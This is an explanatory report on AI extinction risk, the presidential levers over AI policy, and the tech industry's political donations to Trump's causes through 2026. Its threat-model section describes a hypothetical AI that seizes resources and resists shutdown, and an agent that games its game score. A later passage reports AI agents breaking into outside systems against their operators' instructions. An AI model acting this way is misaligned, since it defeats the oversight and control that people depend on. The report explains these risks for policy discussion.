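# AI Extinction Risk, the US Presidency and Tech Industry Money in Federal AI Policy

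## The basics of AI extinction risk, presidential power and political money

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. It is narrower than catastrophic risk, which covers any very large harm, though people who argue about AI policy often conflate the two. The debate was mostly among researchers until 2023, when the heads of several leading AI companies signed a public warning and the question reached the White House. Presidents Joe Biden (2021–2025) and Donald Trump (in office again since January 2025) have responded very differently. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, have become large political spenders, as have their executives and investors. To judge how far that money shapes policy, readers need some knowledge of the alleged danger and of the laws on presidential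 power and political spending.

### How AI could cause extinction, and why some doubt it

One route is misuse. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* gives the usual examples: AI could make it much easier for a hostile group to design a biological weapon, launch a devastating cyberattack or cripple vital infrastructure. Most such attacks would leave survivors, so misuse comes up more often in arguments about catastrophe than about extinction.

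The other route is loss of control, and it has more steps. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from a Washington think tank, lays them out clearly even though it concludes that the danger is remote:

1. Developers build AI that matches people at most mental work, including AI research.
2. They set it to improving AI. Each generation helps to build the next, faster than people could, until the result is superintelligence: AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks.
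3. Developers still cannot reliably specify what they want. This is the alignment problem, and it already shows up in small systems. When researchers trained an agent to collect points in a computer racing game, it went round in circles collecting points and never won the race.
4. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and harder to reach after a shutdown. A very capable system with a slightly wrong goal would therefore tend to gather resources and resist being switched off.
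5. People who tried to stop it would be up against something much cleverer than they are, and would probably lose.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates the risk with a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paper clips, and which ends up fighting humanity for the materials. The argument does not require the machine to be conscious or to hate anyone. Brookings rejects the reply that AI is only a tool that does what people tell it, because the argument is about badly specified instructions.

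Doubters mostly attack the first two steps. In July 2025 Brookings held that exponential growth in a finite system cannot go on forever, that progress had already slowed, and that no AI agent came close to doing research even at the level of an ordinary human technician. It cited a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. Governments, on this view, should spend their limited attention on harms that are already here. (Meta, which builds AI models, is an unrestricted donor to Brookings, which says that donations do not influence its findings.)

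The part about slowing progress has held up poorly. Over the following year, Axios reports, frontier models made very large gains in autonomy, hacking and speeding up AI research. Doubts about the later steps have held up better. Much would have to happen between software misbehaving and every human dying, and people would presumably react along the way. Some forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before an enormous one could happen.

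### The 2023 statement and the published estimates

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that the world should make it a "global priority" to reduce the danger of human extinction from AI, as with pandemics and nuclear war. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement includes no probability of extinction and no policy proposal, so people who disagree about both could sign it.

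The usual source for probabilities of extinction is a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives more detail on the 1,321 answers to one version of the question. The median was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Without the most extreme tenth, the answers still ranged from 0% to 70%.

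That question was about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A future in which everyone lives but machines hold all the power would count, so the figures are an upper bound on these researchers' estimates for extinction alone.

Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and at 1% and 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans by 2030.

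The most widely quoted estimates are personal ones. Axios lists Hinton at 10–20% for extinction and Elon Musk at up to 20%. Amodei's 25% was for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean that everyone dies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% in September 2026, during a wave of warnings by AI company staff. None of these estimates comes with a method that an outsider could check, and the surveys only collect such judgments. Kauk notes that estimates from superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting events) and subject experts have differed about tenfold. A president can find respectable estimates to support either taking the risk seriously or setting it aside.

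### What a president can do alone

Congress makes federal law and decides what the government may spend. The president runs the agencies that carry out the law, and much of AI policy since 2023 has come from the executive branch.

A president's quickest tool is the executive order, a written instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote, and the next president can revoke it just as quickly. It must rest on the Constitution or on a law Congress has already passed. The Congressional Research Service's *The State of Campaign Finance Policy* (2025) states that executive orders do not alter statutes. A president can order the Commerce Department to write safety tests for AI, but cannot make it a crime to skip them by order alone.

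Agency rules bind companies directly, but only where Congress has given the agency the power to make them. Agencies usually have to publish a draft and take comments, and courts can strike down the final rule. In February 2025, Trump tightened his control over this process by ordering many agencies, including some that had operated with some independence from the White House, to send significant rules there for review. The order was soon challenged in court.

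Appointments matter because officials have wide discretion. The Senate must confirm senior officials, but not White House advisers or members of most advisory panels. *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) describes the Republican Senate preparing to confirm more than 100 Trump nominees at once in December 2026, shortly before Democrats take control of the chamber and can block them.

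The government is also a very large customer, and a president can set conditions on the AI that agencies buy. A company may refuse the conditions and lose the sale. Export controls are mandatory, and the government can impose them without a new law. Existing statutes let the Commerce Department require a licence before chips, software or technical knowledge reach foreigners, including those inside the United States. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on June 12, 2026, the government used an export-control directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models already on the market.

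The president can have the Justice Department sue a company or a state, though a judge decides the outcome. He can veto a bill, and Congress can override him only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. He can also ask companies to make voluntary commitments. They often agree, perhaps because they expect something worse if they refuse, but there is usually no penalty for breaking these commitments.

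Congress would have to pass a law to license all frontier models, create a new regulator with its own budget, or impose a general duty to submit to government testing. A broad override of state AI laws, which lawyers call preemption, would also require an act of Congress. A valid federal statute overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and an agency rule made under powers from Congress can do the same, but an executive order alone cannot. A president who dislikes a state's AI law can press Congress for a statute, have the Justice Department argue in court that the state law violates the Constitution or existing federal law, or try to withhold federal grants within any limits Congress has set on them.

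### The legal forms of political money

Money given directly to candidates is the most tightly controlled kind. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, lists the caps in *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025). One person may give a candidate $3,500 per election, or $7,000 in all, because the primary and the general election count separately. Companies may not give to candidates from their own funds. The limits for parties are far looser. The Congressional Research Service calculates that an individual could give national party committees $1,063,200 a year, including all their special accounts. A 2014 Supreme Court ruling removed the cap on a donor's total, so a rich donor can give the maximum to hundreds of candidates. Campaigns and parties must file monthly or quarterly reports naming anyone who gives more than $200.

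A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its spending with them. Two court rulings in 2010 made this possible, and companies may donate too. Super PACs must name donors who give more than $200, but in a year without a federal general election they may file only twice, so a donation made in January may not be disclosed until the end of July. They must report independent election spending of $10,000 or more within 48 hours, and just before an election the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. These faster reports list what a super PAC bought but not who provided the money.

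Inaugural funds have even fewer rules. A president-elect appoints a committee to pay for the parade, galas and balls. According to the FEC's *Inaugural committee reports*, donations to the committee have no upper limit and companies may give. Foreign nationals may not donate. The committee must name donors of $200 or more by the 90th day after the ceremony, but it need not disclose how it spent the money or what happened to any surplus, which the watchdog group Public Citizen criticizes. Inaugural gifts attract so much suspicion because they come too late to help anyone win the election and go to someone the donors know is about to take power.

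Some nonprofits, chiefly advocacy groups and trade associations, may also buy election advertising, as long as politics is not their main activity. They must report the spending to the FEC but name only the donors who earmarked money for it. Critics call this spending dark money. The *DISCLOSE Act of 2026 One Pager* (2026), from Senator Whitehouse's office, puts it at more than $1.9 billion in 2024, up from less than $5 million in 2006. The senator is promoting a bill to force disclosure, so he has a reason to stress the figure. Defenders of anonymity answer that donors to unpopular causes face harassment once their names become public.

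Between elections, clients can pay lobbyists to persuade officials. *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), an annual audit by Congress's watchdog agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the reports lobbyists file. Each quarter, they report the client's name, the income or expenses, the general issues, and the chambers and agencies they approached. Twice a year, they list their political contributions. But a person who spends less than 20% of their working time for a client on lobbying does not count as a lobbyist.

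The courts have been loosening these rules. On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates, but left the caps on gifts to candidates and parties in place. According to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), the Court holds that the government may restrict political money only to prevent corruption or its appearance, where corruption means giving money in exchange for an official act. Preventing a donor's "undue influence" is no longer a sufficient reason. The law therefore allows much of what worries critics of the AI industry, such as donors getting a hearing that others do not.

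Enforcement has been weak too. The FEC needs a quorum of four commissioners to act, and it lost that quorum in the spring of 2025. Greenwood counts 19 months without a quorum, covering most of the 2026 midterm campaign, and a backlog of more than 300 enforcement matters. On December 7, 2026 the Senate was due to vote on two nominees who would restore the quorum. The commission kept publishing donors' names throughout, even though nobody was punishing violations.

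### Where $10 million could go

Imagine an American software investor with $10 million to spend on politics, starting in January 2025. She could lawfully divide it like this:

| Recipient | Amount | Legal cap | What the public would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate for the House | $7,000 | $3,500 each for the primary and the general election | Her name and the amount, by mid-April |
| One party's national committees | $1,063,200 | The same sum per year | Her name and the amounts, in monthly reports from February |
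| The inaugural committee | $1,000,000 | None | Her name and the amount, by April 20; nothing about how the committee used it |
| A super PAC | $5,000,000 | None | Her name and the amount, possibly not until July 31 |
| An advocacy nonprofit | $2,500,000 | None | Nothing, unless she earmarks the gift for election spending |
| A lobbying firm | $429,800 | None | Her name as client, the fees, the issues and the agencies, every quarter |

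Public records would name her as the donor of about three-quarters of the money within a year or so. To stay anonymous, she could give the whole $10 million to the nonprofit. If the nonprofit then chose to fund a super PAC, the super PAC's report would list the nonprofit as the donor.

Her own conversations would not appear in any of these filings. If she called the president to argue against an AI safety rule, she would not have to register, because an occasional call falls far short of the 20% threshold.

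## What Biden and Trump have said about AI danger

Joe Biden treated AI as a serious risk for government to manage, but rarely mentioned extinction. Donald Trump has called AI alarming, agreed that it should have a kill switch, denied any concern about extinction and, in December 2026, wondered whether it might be "too super". Since returning to office, he has consistently said that the United States must stay ahead and that government should not slow the technology down.

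### Biden, 2023–2025

On June 1, 2023, two days after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, Biden told graduating Air Force Academy cadets that he had met eight leading AI scientists in the Oval Office. He said some of them were very worried that AI could "overtake human thinking and planning". He did not say whether he shared that worry, and added that AI was also an incredible opportunity. His later remarks dealt mostly with nearer-term harms such as fraud, discrimination and threats to national security. He signed his main AI order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), that October, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

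Biden's best-known warning came in his farewell address on January 15, 2025. He said he was as concerned about a "tech-industrial complex" as President Eisenhower had been about a "military-industrial complex" in his own farewell address in 1961. Biden used the phrase mainly to warn that a few very rich men would hold too much power over the country. He also called AI perhaps the most consequential technology of all time, and said that without safeguards it could threaten Americans' rights, privacy, work and security. He added that America, and not China, must lead the world in developing it. Trump agreed with him about the race with China, but the two presidents disagreed about how much regulation the race allows.

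### Trump before September 2026

As a candidate, Trump sounded more worried than Biden. In February 2024 he told Fox Business that AI was "maybe the most dangerous thing out there", though he was talking mostly about faked video. In June 2024, on Logan Paul's podcast, he agreed that AI was alarming and mentioned "those people that say it takes over the human race". He neither endorsed nor rejected that idea, and went on to talk about beating China and how much electricity that would require.

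Trump's written orders in office have shown little of this unease. His December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* in the Federal Register (2025), opens with the claim that American leadership in AI will promote security and "dominance across many domains". His June 2026 order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by crediting that leadership to American talent and to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

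Trump made his most safety-minded remark between those two orders. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed security experts with its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Asked in an interview that Fox Business aired on April 15 whether AI needed safeguards or a kill switch, Trump replied that "there should be". The Future of Life Institute, which opposes building superhuman AI at all, responded in *FLI's President and CEO on Trump's support for an AI 'kill switch'* (2026). Its president, Anthony Aguirre, said Trump was "exactly right" and argued that the switch would have to be in the chips. Software controls might fail against a system good at breaking software, whereas AI chips already have security features like those that let an owner shut down a stolen phone remotely.

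A kill switch matters most to someone who takes loss of control seriously, but the question Trump was asked also mentioned ordinary safeguards. His three-word answer didn't specify which systems would need a switch or who would control it.

### The warnings of September 2026

In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of text. He had previously worked at OpenAI. In a post on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by 2030. Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, gave his estimate of more than 10%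 while agreeing with this post.

Other employees of the two companies spoke up in the following days. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a one-in-ten risk of extinction within ten years was "not unreasonable". Members of Congress proposed new rules, and the European Commission called for global ones.

Unlike in earlier scares, the heads of the companies joined in. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing its most advanced work and hoped others would do the same, according to people who described the private meeting to Bloomberg. On September 12 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a three-step plan to pace development and gain time to manage the risks. TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* reports that he asked for an industry-wide slowdown, outside audits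 and internationally coordinated guardrails. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the plan at once. Anthropic had already said in June that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported.

The industry was divided. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that frontier models run on, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta played down the danger of runaway AI and said each company was responsible for the safety of its own products.

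### Trump's answers

Trump first answered a question about extinction on Thursday, September 10, as he was leaving Dallas. Reporters asked whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said. He was concerned that the country would be in "a very bad position" if it failed to "win AI". He said the US led China by about a year, and that people consider that a lot.

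Over the next few days, Trump went from discussing the danger to criticizing the people warning about it. On September 13, he blamed "very negative forces" for the alarm, according to CNA's *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026). The next day he posted on Truth Social that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The New Daily's *Trump* (2026) also quotes him arguing that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies, and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers pleases only China. He said his administration had already stopped AI people, including Amodei, from doing bad things, and accused Amodei of now pretending to be a "perfect little angel". That week he also called the safety concerns a hoax.

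The post's claims don't fit together well, because if the danger is a hoax, a clever president has little to guard against. The post makes more sense as a claim that the president should be in charge, since the companies may be dangerous but he can handle them without a new law or a slowdown.

*Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026), from the left-leaning news site Raw Story, reports that on September 21 Trump made fun of people who had said "We'll all be dead" and insisted that robots would not be attacking humans any time soon. Killer robots are a weak version of the argument. Coxon had written about systems that could "hack anything" and acquire power and resources, which they could do without robot bodies.

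Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week, and the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump did not sound enthusiastic. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that on September 29 he said he had not wanted to do anything with China, "because we're leading". He said there would be no second place in the race and promised to "never stifle the growth" of a technology he described as bigger than the industrial revolution.

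He said this on the day he hosted the executives, including Amodei and Musk, for lunch and announced that they had signed a voluntary accord. He told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and that regulation came automatically from the Justice Department and the FBI. The day before, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Altman said in a television interview on the day of the lunch that his company was "pacing" its progress, which sometimes meant not training a model.

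### The order renaming AI "Super Intelligence"

Trump also responded to public anxiety about AI by changing its name. He presented the idea to the United Nations General Assembly on September 22. Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, reports that in the same speech he vowed to encourage the technology and not to rein it in. He complained that "artificial" makes it sound fake. He then ran a poll on Truth Social, in which "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) confirms that he signed the order a week after the speech.

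*Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an order requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. The order defines SI as whatever federal law already defines as AI, so the legal scope of every AI rule is unchanged. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had 60 days, until November 28, to draft a definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the one in the statute. Trump also posted two pages bearing the order's title, with his signature and those of six technology leaders, including Amodei, who 17 days earlier had proposed slowing the technology down.

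The White House says it changed the name because today's systems far exceed what people imagined when they coined the old one, and because the new one better captures their "promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities". But researchers and companies already use "superintelligence" to mean a machine that could outthink everybody, which does not yet exist, while the official term also covers existing software such as spam filters. As a result, a senator who proposes to ban superintelligence can seem to be proposing a ban on all AI, and a president who praises Super Intelligence may be praising either a passport chatbot or the hypothetical machine. There is no evidence that Trump wanted this confusion, but it makes his later remarks harder to interpret.

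Compliance has been patchy. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that a State Department page calls a project the department's flagship effort on Super Intelligence and then uses "AI" four times. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep using "AI". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promised that the next Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier model at or near real superintelligence.

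### What Trump has said since

In October Trump called anyone who still says "artificial intelligence" "the enemy". Stanciuc (2026), in *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term 'artificial intelligence'*, points out that the order binds only agencies, and that the courts limit how far Trump can press companies and the news media to follow it. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported in *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026) that he nevertheless said in late November that the term "super intelligence" would be mandatory in the United States.

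Trump's remarks on substance were milder. On November 6, days after the midterm elections, he declared himself "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence" and offered to work with states that want more of it, according to Previty's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026), a celebrity-news story. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China, on November 19 that the risks needed careful management, but that Washington would resist measures that stifled development. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi, in the same exchange, called on the two countries to deal with AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control.

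On December 4, Trump was explaining again why he prefers the new name. "Sometimes it might be too super," he said. "We have to be a little bit careful with that." He may only have been playing on the word, but the remark was softer than "No, I don't have any", and he made it without a reporter asking about extinction.

### The case against slowing down, and the replies

Besides the insults, the administration has a real argument, and its central claim is that losing to China is the greater danger. Suppose advanced AI will give whoever has it first a decisive military and economic advantage, and the United States slows down but China does not. The technology would still be dangerous because China would go on building it, and Americans would also have to live with a rival's dominance. On these assumptions, slowing down alone is worse than racing, even for someone who takes extinction seriously.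 It would also leave the most dangerous decisions to a government that American voters and courts have no power over.

The logic is sound, but it counts only against slowing down alone, and Amodei asked for coordinated international guardrails. A superintelligent system that escaped its makers' control would endanger everyone, whichever country built it, so it makes little sense to speak of a winner. Analysts whom ABC News interviewed for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) called AI a shared risk for the two countries, though they expected competition to hinder cooperation. The most important question is therefore whether each side could check that the other was keeping to a deal. Nobody has shown that this would work for AI, and Xi gives up nothing by calling for cooperation until he accepts inspections. But Trump has rejected global rules on principle without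 testing whether a checkable deal is possible, and he can't find out whether China would slow down if he never makes an offer.

Trump uses America's claimed one-year lead as a reason to change nothing, but it is also a strong argument for some caution. A country that is a year ahead could spend three months on testing and still be nine months ahead. The administration could answer that a lead is easy to lose, that a three-month pause might last three years, and that estimates of the gap are rough. Those are fair points, but they are also reasons for the government not to rely heavily on the figure, which Trump gave as his own impression ("I would say a year").

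The administration also says it has all the power it needs, and some evidence supports this. The June order directed the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws the White House listed on identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud. The export-control directive against two Anthropic models came the same month, within days of their release. A new statute would have taken far longer and might have been out of date by the time it passed.

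These powers are much better suited to dealing with misuse than with loss of control. Fraud and hacking laws generally require a person who meant to do something wrong. By mid-September there had been several reports of AI agents getting into outside systems against their operators' instructions, and in such cases there may be no guilty person to charge. Prosecution also comes after the harm, so it is no use against extinction. Export controls can act sooner, but they are designed to keep technology from foreigners, and a system that its American developers cannot control is just as dangerous when only Americans have access to it.

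Another objection is that Trump's position requires too much trust. In *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?*, written for a group of former national security officials, Cash (2026) asks why Trump seems to believe that he alone should govern an intelligence he describes as superior to people. Even a reader who trusts Trump's judgement has to consider his successors, who will inherit the same models and wide discretion over whether to act.

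David Sacks, the venture capitalist whom Trump made his AI and crypto adviser, has argued most forcefully that warnings about AI serve the companies that issue them. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of using fear-mongering to pursue regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the regulated industry or some firms in it instead of the public. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that on September 16, 2026, he described the panic as a ploy and suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation.

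This argument is economically plausible. Anthropic and OpenAI can pay for audits and lawyers that a start-up could not afford. A slowdown agreed today would keep the current leaders ahead. And a company that says its product could kill everyone is also telling investors that the product is powerful.

The claim about Coxon also has some support. Goertzel (2026) argues in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that Coxon belonged to an organized movement worried about AI extinction before he joined either company, and that his exit was part of its media strategy. Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, is critical of that movement but still thinks Coxon's fear is sincere, and people often plan publicity for things they believe.

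The facts about who gained fit Sacks's theory less well. Coxon attacked Anthropic and OpenAI by name, and by most accounts left two months before his shares vested. Hinton gave up his job at Google in 2023 to speak freely. The Future of Life Institute, which wants much stricter rules than the companies do, publicly condemned Anthropic's "reckless race" in November 2026. OpenAI gave something up, at least for a while, when it held back a model. If interests discredit a speaker, they also discredit Huang, whose company would sell fewer chips in a slowdown. Motive is a good reason to check a claim and to look hard at the rules a company proposes, but it doesn't affect whether the machines can be controlled.

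### Vance, Bessent and other officials

Vice President JD Vance set the administration's tone early. In February 2025 he told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He was more candid about the dilemma three months later, when Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* asked him in an interview whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause as well. His answer relied on the race with China without claiming that the United States was ahead, and it left open that the danger could be real. Vance attended the September lunch with the executives.

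Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has talked about AI mainly as a subject for negotiation. On November 20, back from Shenzhen, he said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, also describes the two countries' continuing contest for AI supremacy. The agreement is narrow, and only Bessent's description of it is public. Still, it implies that both countries would be better off limiting some uses of AI together, which Trump's speeches usually do not acknowledge.

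Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke only about AI's benefits at the September 29 event, where he promoted a government chatbot that could soon handle passport applications. Sacks is the most dismissive of the four because he treats the warnings as a tactic. Vance and Bessent accept there is a problem but disagree with the companies' critics over what China would do about it. None of the four endorsed the extinction argument in these remarks.

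### Belief and policy

Nobody outside Trump's circle can know what he believes about extinction. He made his statements to an interviewer, reporters, foreign leaders and his online followers, and he adjusts to his audience more than most politicians do. He may find AI somewhat unnerving and have decided not to dwell on it, or he may have no settled view and dislike being told what to do by Amodei; the evidence fits both explanations equally well.

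Trump's policy is clearer. In office he has consistently refused to slow AI development, and he has opposed any rule he thinks would let China catch up. His refusal extends to measures that make sense mainly if extinction is a real possibility, such as a pause or an international limit on superintelligence. His statements are a good guide to how he will respond to such proposals.

Trump's statements are a much poorer guide to his policy on AI dangers short of extinction. Between his remark about a kill switch and his flat denial in Dallas, his government set up voluntary pre-release testing of frontier models and cut off access to two of them. In the weeks after the denial, it agreed to an incident channel with China and signed an accord with the companies whose warnings he had called a hoax. None of these steps requires believing that AI could cause human extinction, because a model that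 can break into banks is reason enough to take them.

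## Tech donations to Trump's causes and industry access to the White House

Technology companies, executives and investors have given hundreds of millions of dollars to Trump's campaign and causes since 2024, more than half of it from Elon Musk. Many of the same people have dined with the president, travelled with him or joined his science council. This access lets them put their case directly to officials, but it does not guarantee the decisions they want. Donations and access are also less closely related than one might expect.

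### Gifts since 2024

Public Citizen's *Big Tech Embraces Trump* is the fullest list of gifts from the industry. It draws on FEC data, though its authors are openly hostile to the donors. For MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump, there is a better source for the first half of 2025 in the group's own filing, MAGA Inc.'s *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2025). These are the main gifts from people and companies with large interests in AI:

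| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Elon Musk, with Tesla and SpaceX | Groups backing Trump and other Republicans | $291 million |
| 2024 | Marc Andreessen, venture capitalist | Pro-Trump groups | More than $5 million |
| 2024 | Ben Horowitz, his business partner | A pro-Trump super PAC | $2.5 million |
| 2024 | David Sacks, venture capitalist | Pro-Trump committees | $400,000, plus a fundraiser that brought in $12 million |
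| 2024–2025 | Sam Altman of OpenAI, Tim Cook of Apple, Musk, Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia | Inaugural fund | $1 million each |
| January 14, 2025 | Tools for Humanity, a start-up that Altman co-founded | MAGA Inc. | $5 million |
| January 14, 2025 | AMD, a chipmaker | MAGA Inc. | $1 million |
| February 3 and March 31, 2025 | Andreessen | MAGA Inc. | $3 million |
| February 4 and March 31, 2025 | Horowitz | MAGA Inc. | $3 million |
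| June 27, 2025 | Musk | MAGA Inc. | $5 million |
| September 2025 | Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna | MAGA Inc. | $25 million |
| No date given | Google | White House ballroom | $22 million, through a legal settlement |
| No date given | Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir | White House ballroom | Undisclosed |

In September 2026, Raw Story's *'Blockbuster story' links $50 million pro-Trump contributions to death of major safeguard* (2026) relayed an investigation by The Lever, another left-leaning outlet, into four of the MAGA Inc. gifts, which arrived before the administration dropped a Biden-era reporting rule for AI companies. Three of the four figures are right. The 2025 filing lists the $5 million from Tools for Humanity and the $5 million from Musk. TRT World's *Trump-aligned MAGA Inc enters 2026 with nearly $300M* (2026), a Reuters report on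 a later filing, confirms the $25 million but credits it all to Greg Brockman, while Raw Story and Public Citizen describe it as a joint gift with his wife.

The fourth figure, $9 million from Andreessen and Horowitz in March 2025, does not match the filing. Together they gave $6 million in the first half of the year, $5 million of it on March 31. The $9 million total could be correct if they gave another $3 million after June, but then the March date would be wrong.

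AI money is a fairly small part of what MAGA Inc. has raised. PaidForPolitics' *Who funds MAGA INC.?* (2026) puts the group's receipts at $449.4 million from the start of 2025 to October 14, 2026. MAGA Inc.'s latest filing, *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), adds $9.9 million up to November 23. The gifts to MAGA Inc. in the table add up to $42 million, or about 9% of these combined receipts. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because many smaller donors and investors have some money in AI.

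The super PAC's biggest donors are the company that runs the Crypto.com exchange and Miriam Adelson, whose fortune comes from casinos. *Trump-aligned MAGA Inc builds stockpile of more than $400 million* (Singh, 2026) lists June 2026 donations from the cryptocurrency investors Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss and from Jared Isaacman, a technology billionaire who by then was running NASA. In August, Phillip Sarofim, a venture capitalist with a large investment in satellite communications, gave $1 million. By November 23, the group had spent all but $3.5 million, mostly around the midterms.

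Public Citizen's own headline figure for Big Tech's gifts to Trump and his party is much larger, at $653 million or more. Musk gave $361 million of the $653 million, more than half, including $70 million for the 2026 elections. He had fallen out with Trump in public a few months after helping him win. Another $116 million came from Jeff and Janine Yass. Jeff Yass is a Wall Street trader, but Public Citizen counts him as Big Tech because he invests in ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Without these three donors, the total falls to about $176 million, which includes legal settlements and a payment for a film.

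A much wider group gave to the inaugural fund. Technology companies and executives contributed $35 million, about 15% of the record $239 million it raised, and cryptocurrency businesses gave another $15 million. So many companies gave exactly $1 million that it seems to have been the standard amount. Amazon also streamed the ceremony, which Public Citizen counts as a second gift worth $1 million.

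Donations to the ballroom replacing the East Wing of the White House are the least documented. Trump has said the ballroom could cost $400 million, according to CNN's *Trump's super PAC builds a nearly $300 million cash stockpile* (2026). FEC filings do not cover these gifts because they are not election spending, and most of the technology donors have not said how much they gave. Google's $22 million contribution is public because it was part of a legal settlement with Trump. Meta's settlement with him sent the same amount to his future presidential library. Public Citizen counts both payments as gifts, although each also settled a lawsuit.

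Trump has talked about MAGA Inc. as if it were his, saying, "This is my money that I control." Crosby and Sims (2026) quote the remark in *How MAGA Inc. raised so much money* and say the law prohibits such direct control. The FEC had no quorum, so it could not have acted on the remark. Donors who heard it could reasonably conclude that Trump would take a gift to MAGA Inc. as a gift to himself. They were not paying for another Trump campaign, since he cannot run for president again.

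### What donors say about their reasons

Some donors have publicly explained why they gave, which FEC forms do not record. When Altman announced his inaugural gift in December 2024, he said that Trump would lead the country into the age of AI and that he was "eager to support his efforts to ensure America stays ahead". Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, said before the inauguration that Trump seemed to have a lot of energy for cutting regulation and that he wanted to help "because we do have too much regulation in this country".

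Andreessen and Horowitz gave their reasons for backing Trump in a podcast in July 2024. They said they would support any candidate who backed start-ups, which they call "little tech", and complained about Biden's policies on AI, cryptocurrency and competition. They were also annoyed that they had tried and failed to meet Biden. Masnick (2026), in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, argues that the failure to get a meeting was their real grievance and that they wanted access and power all along.

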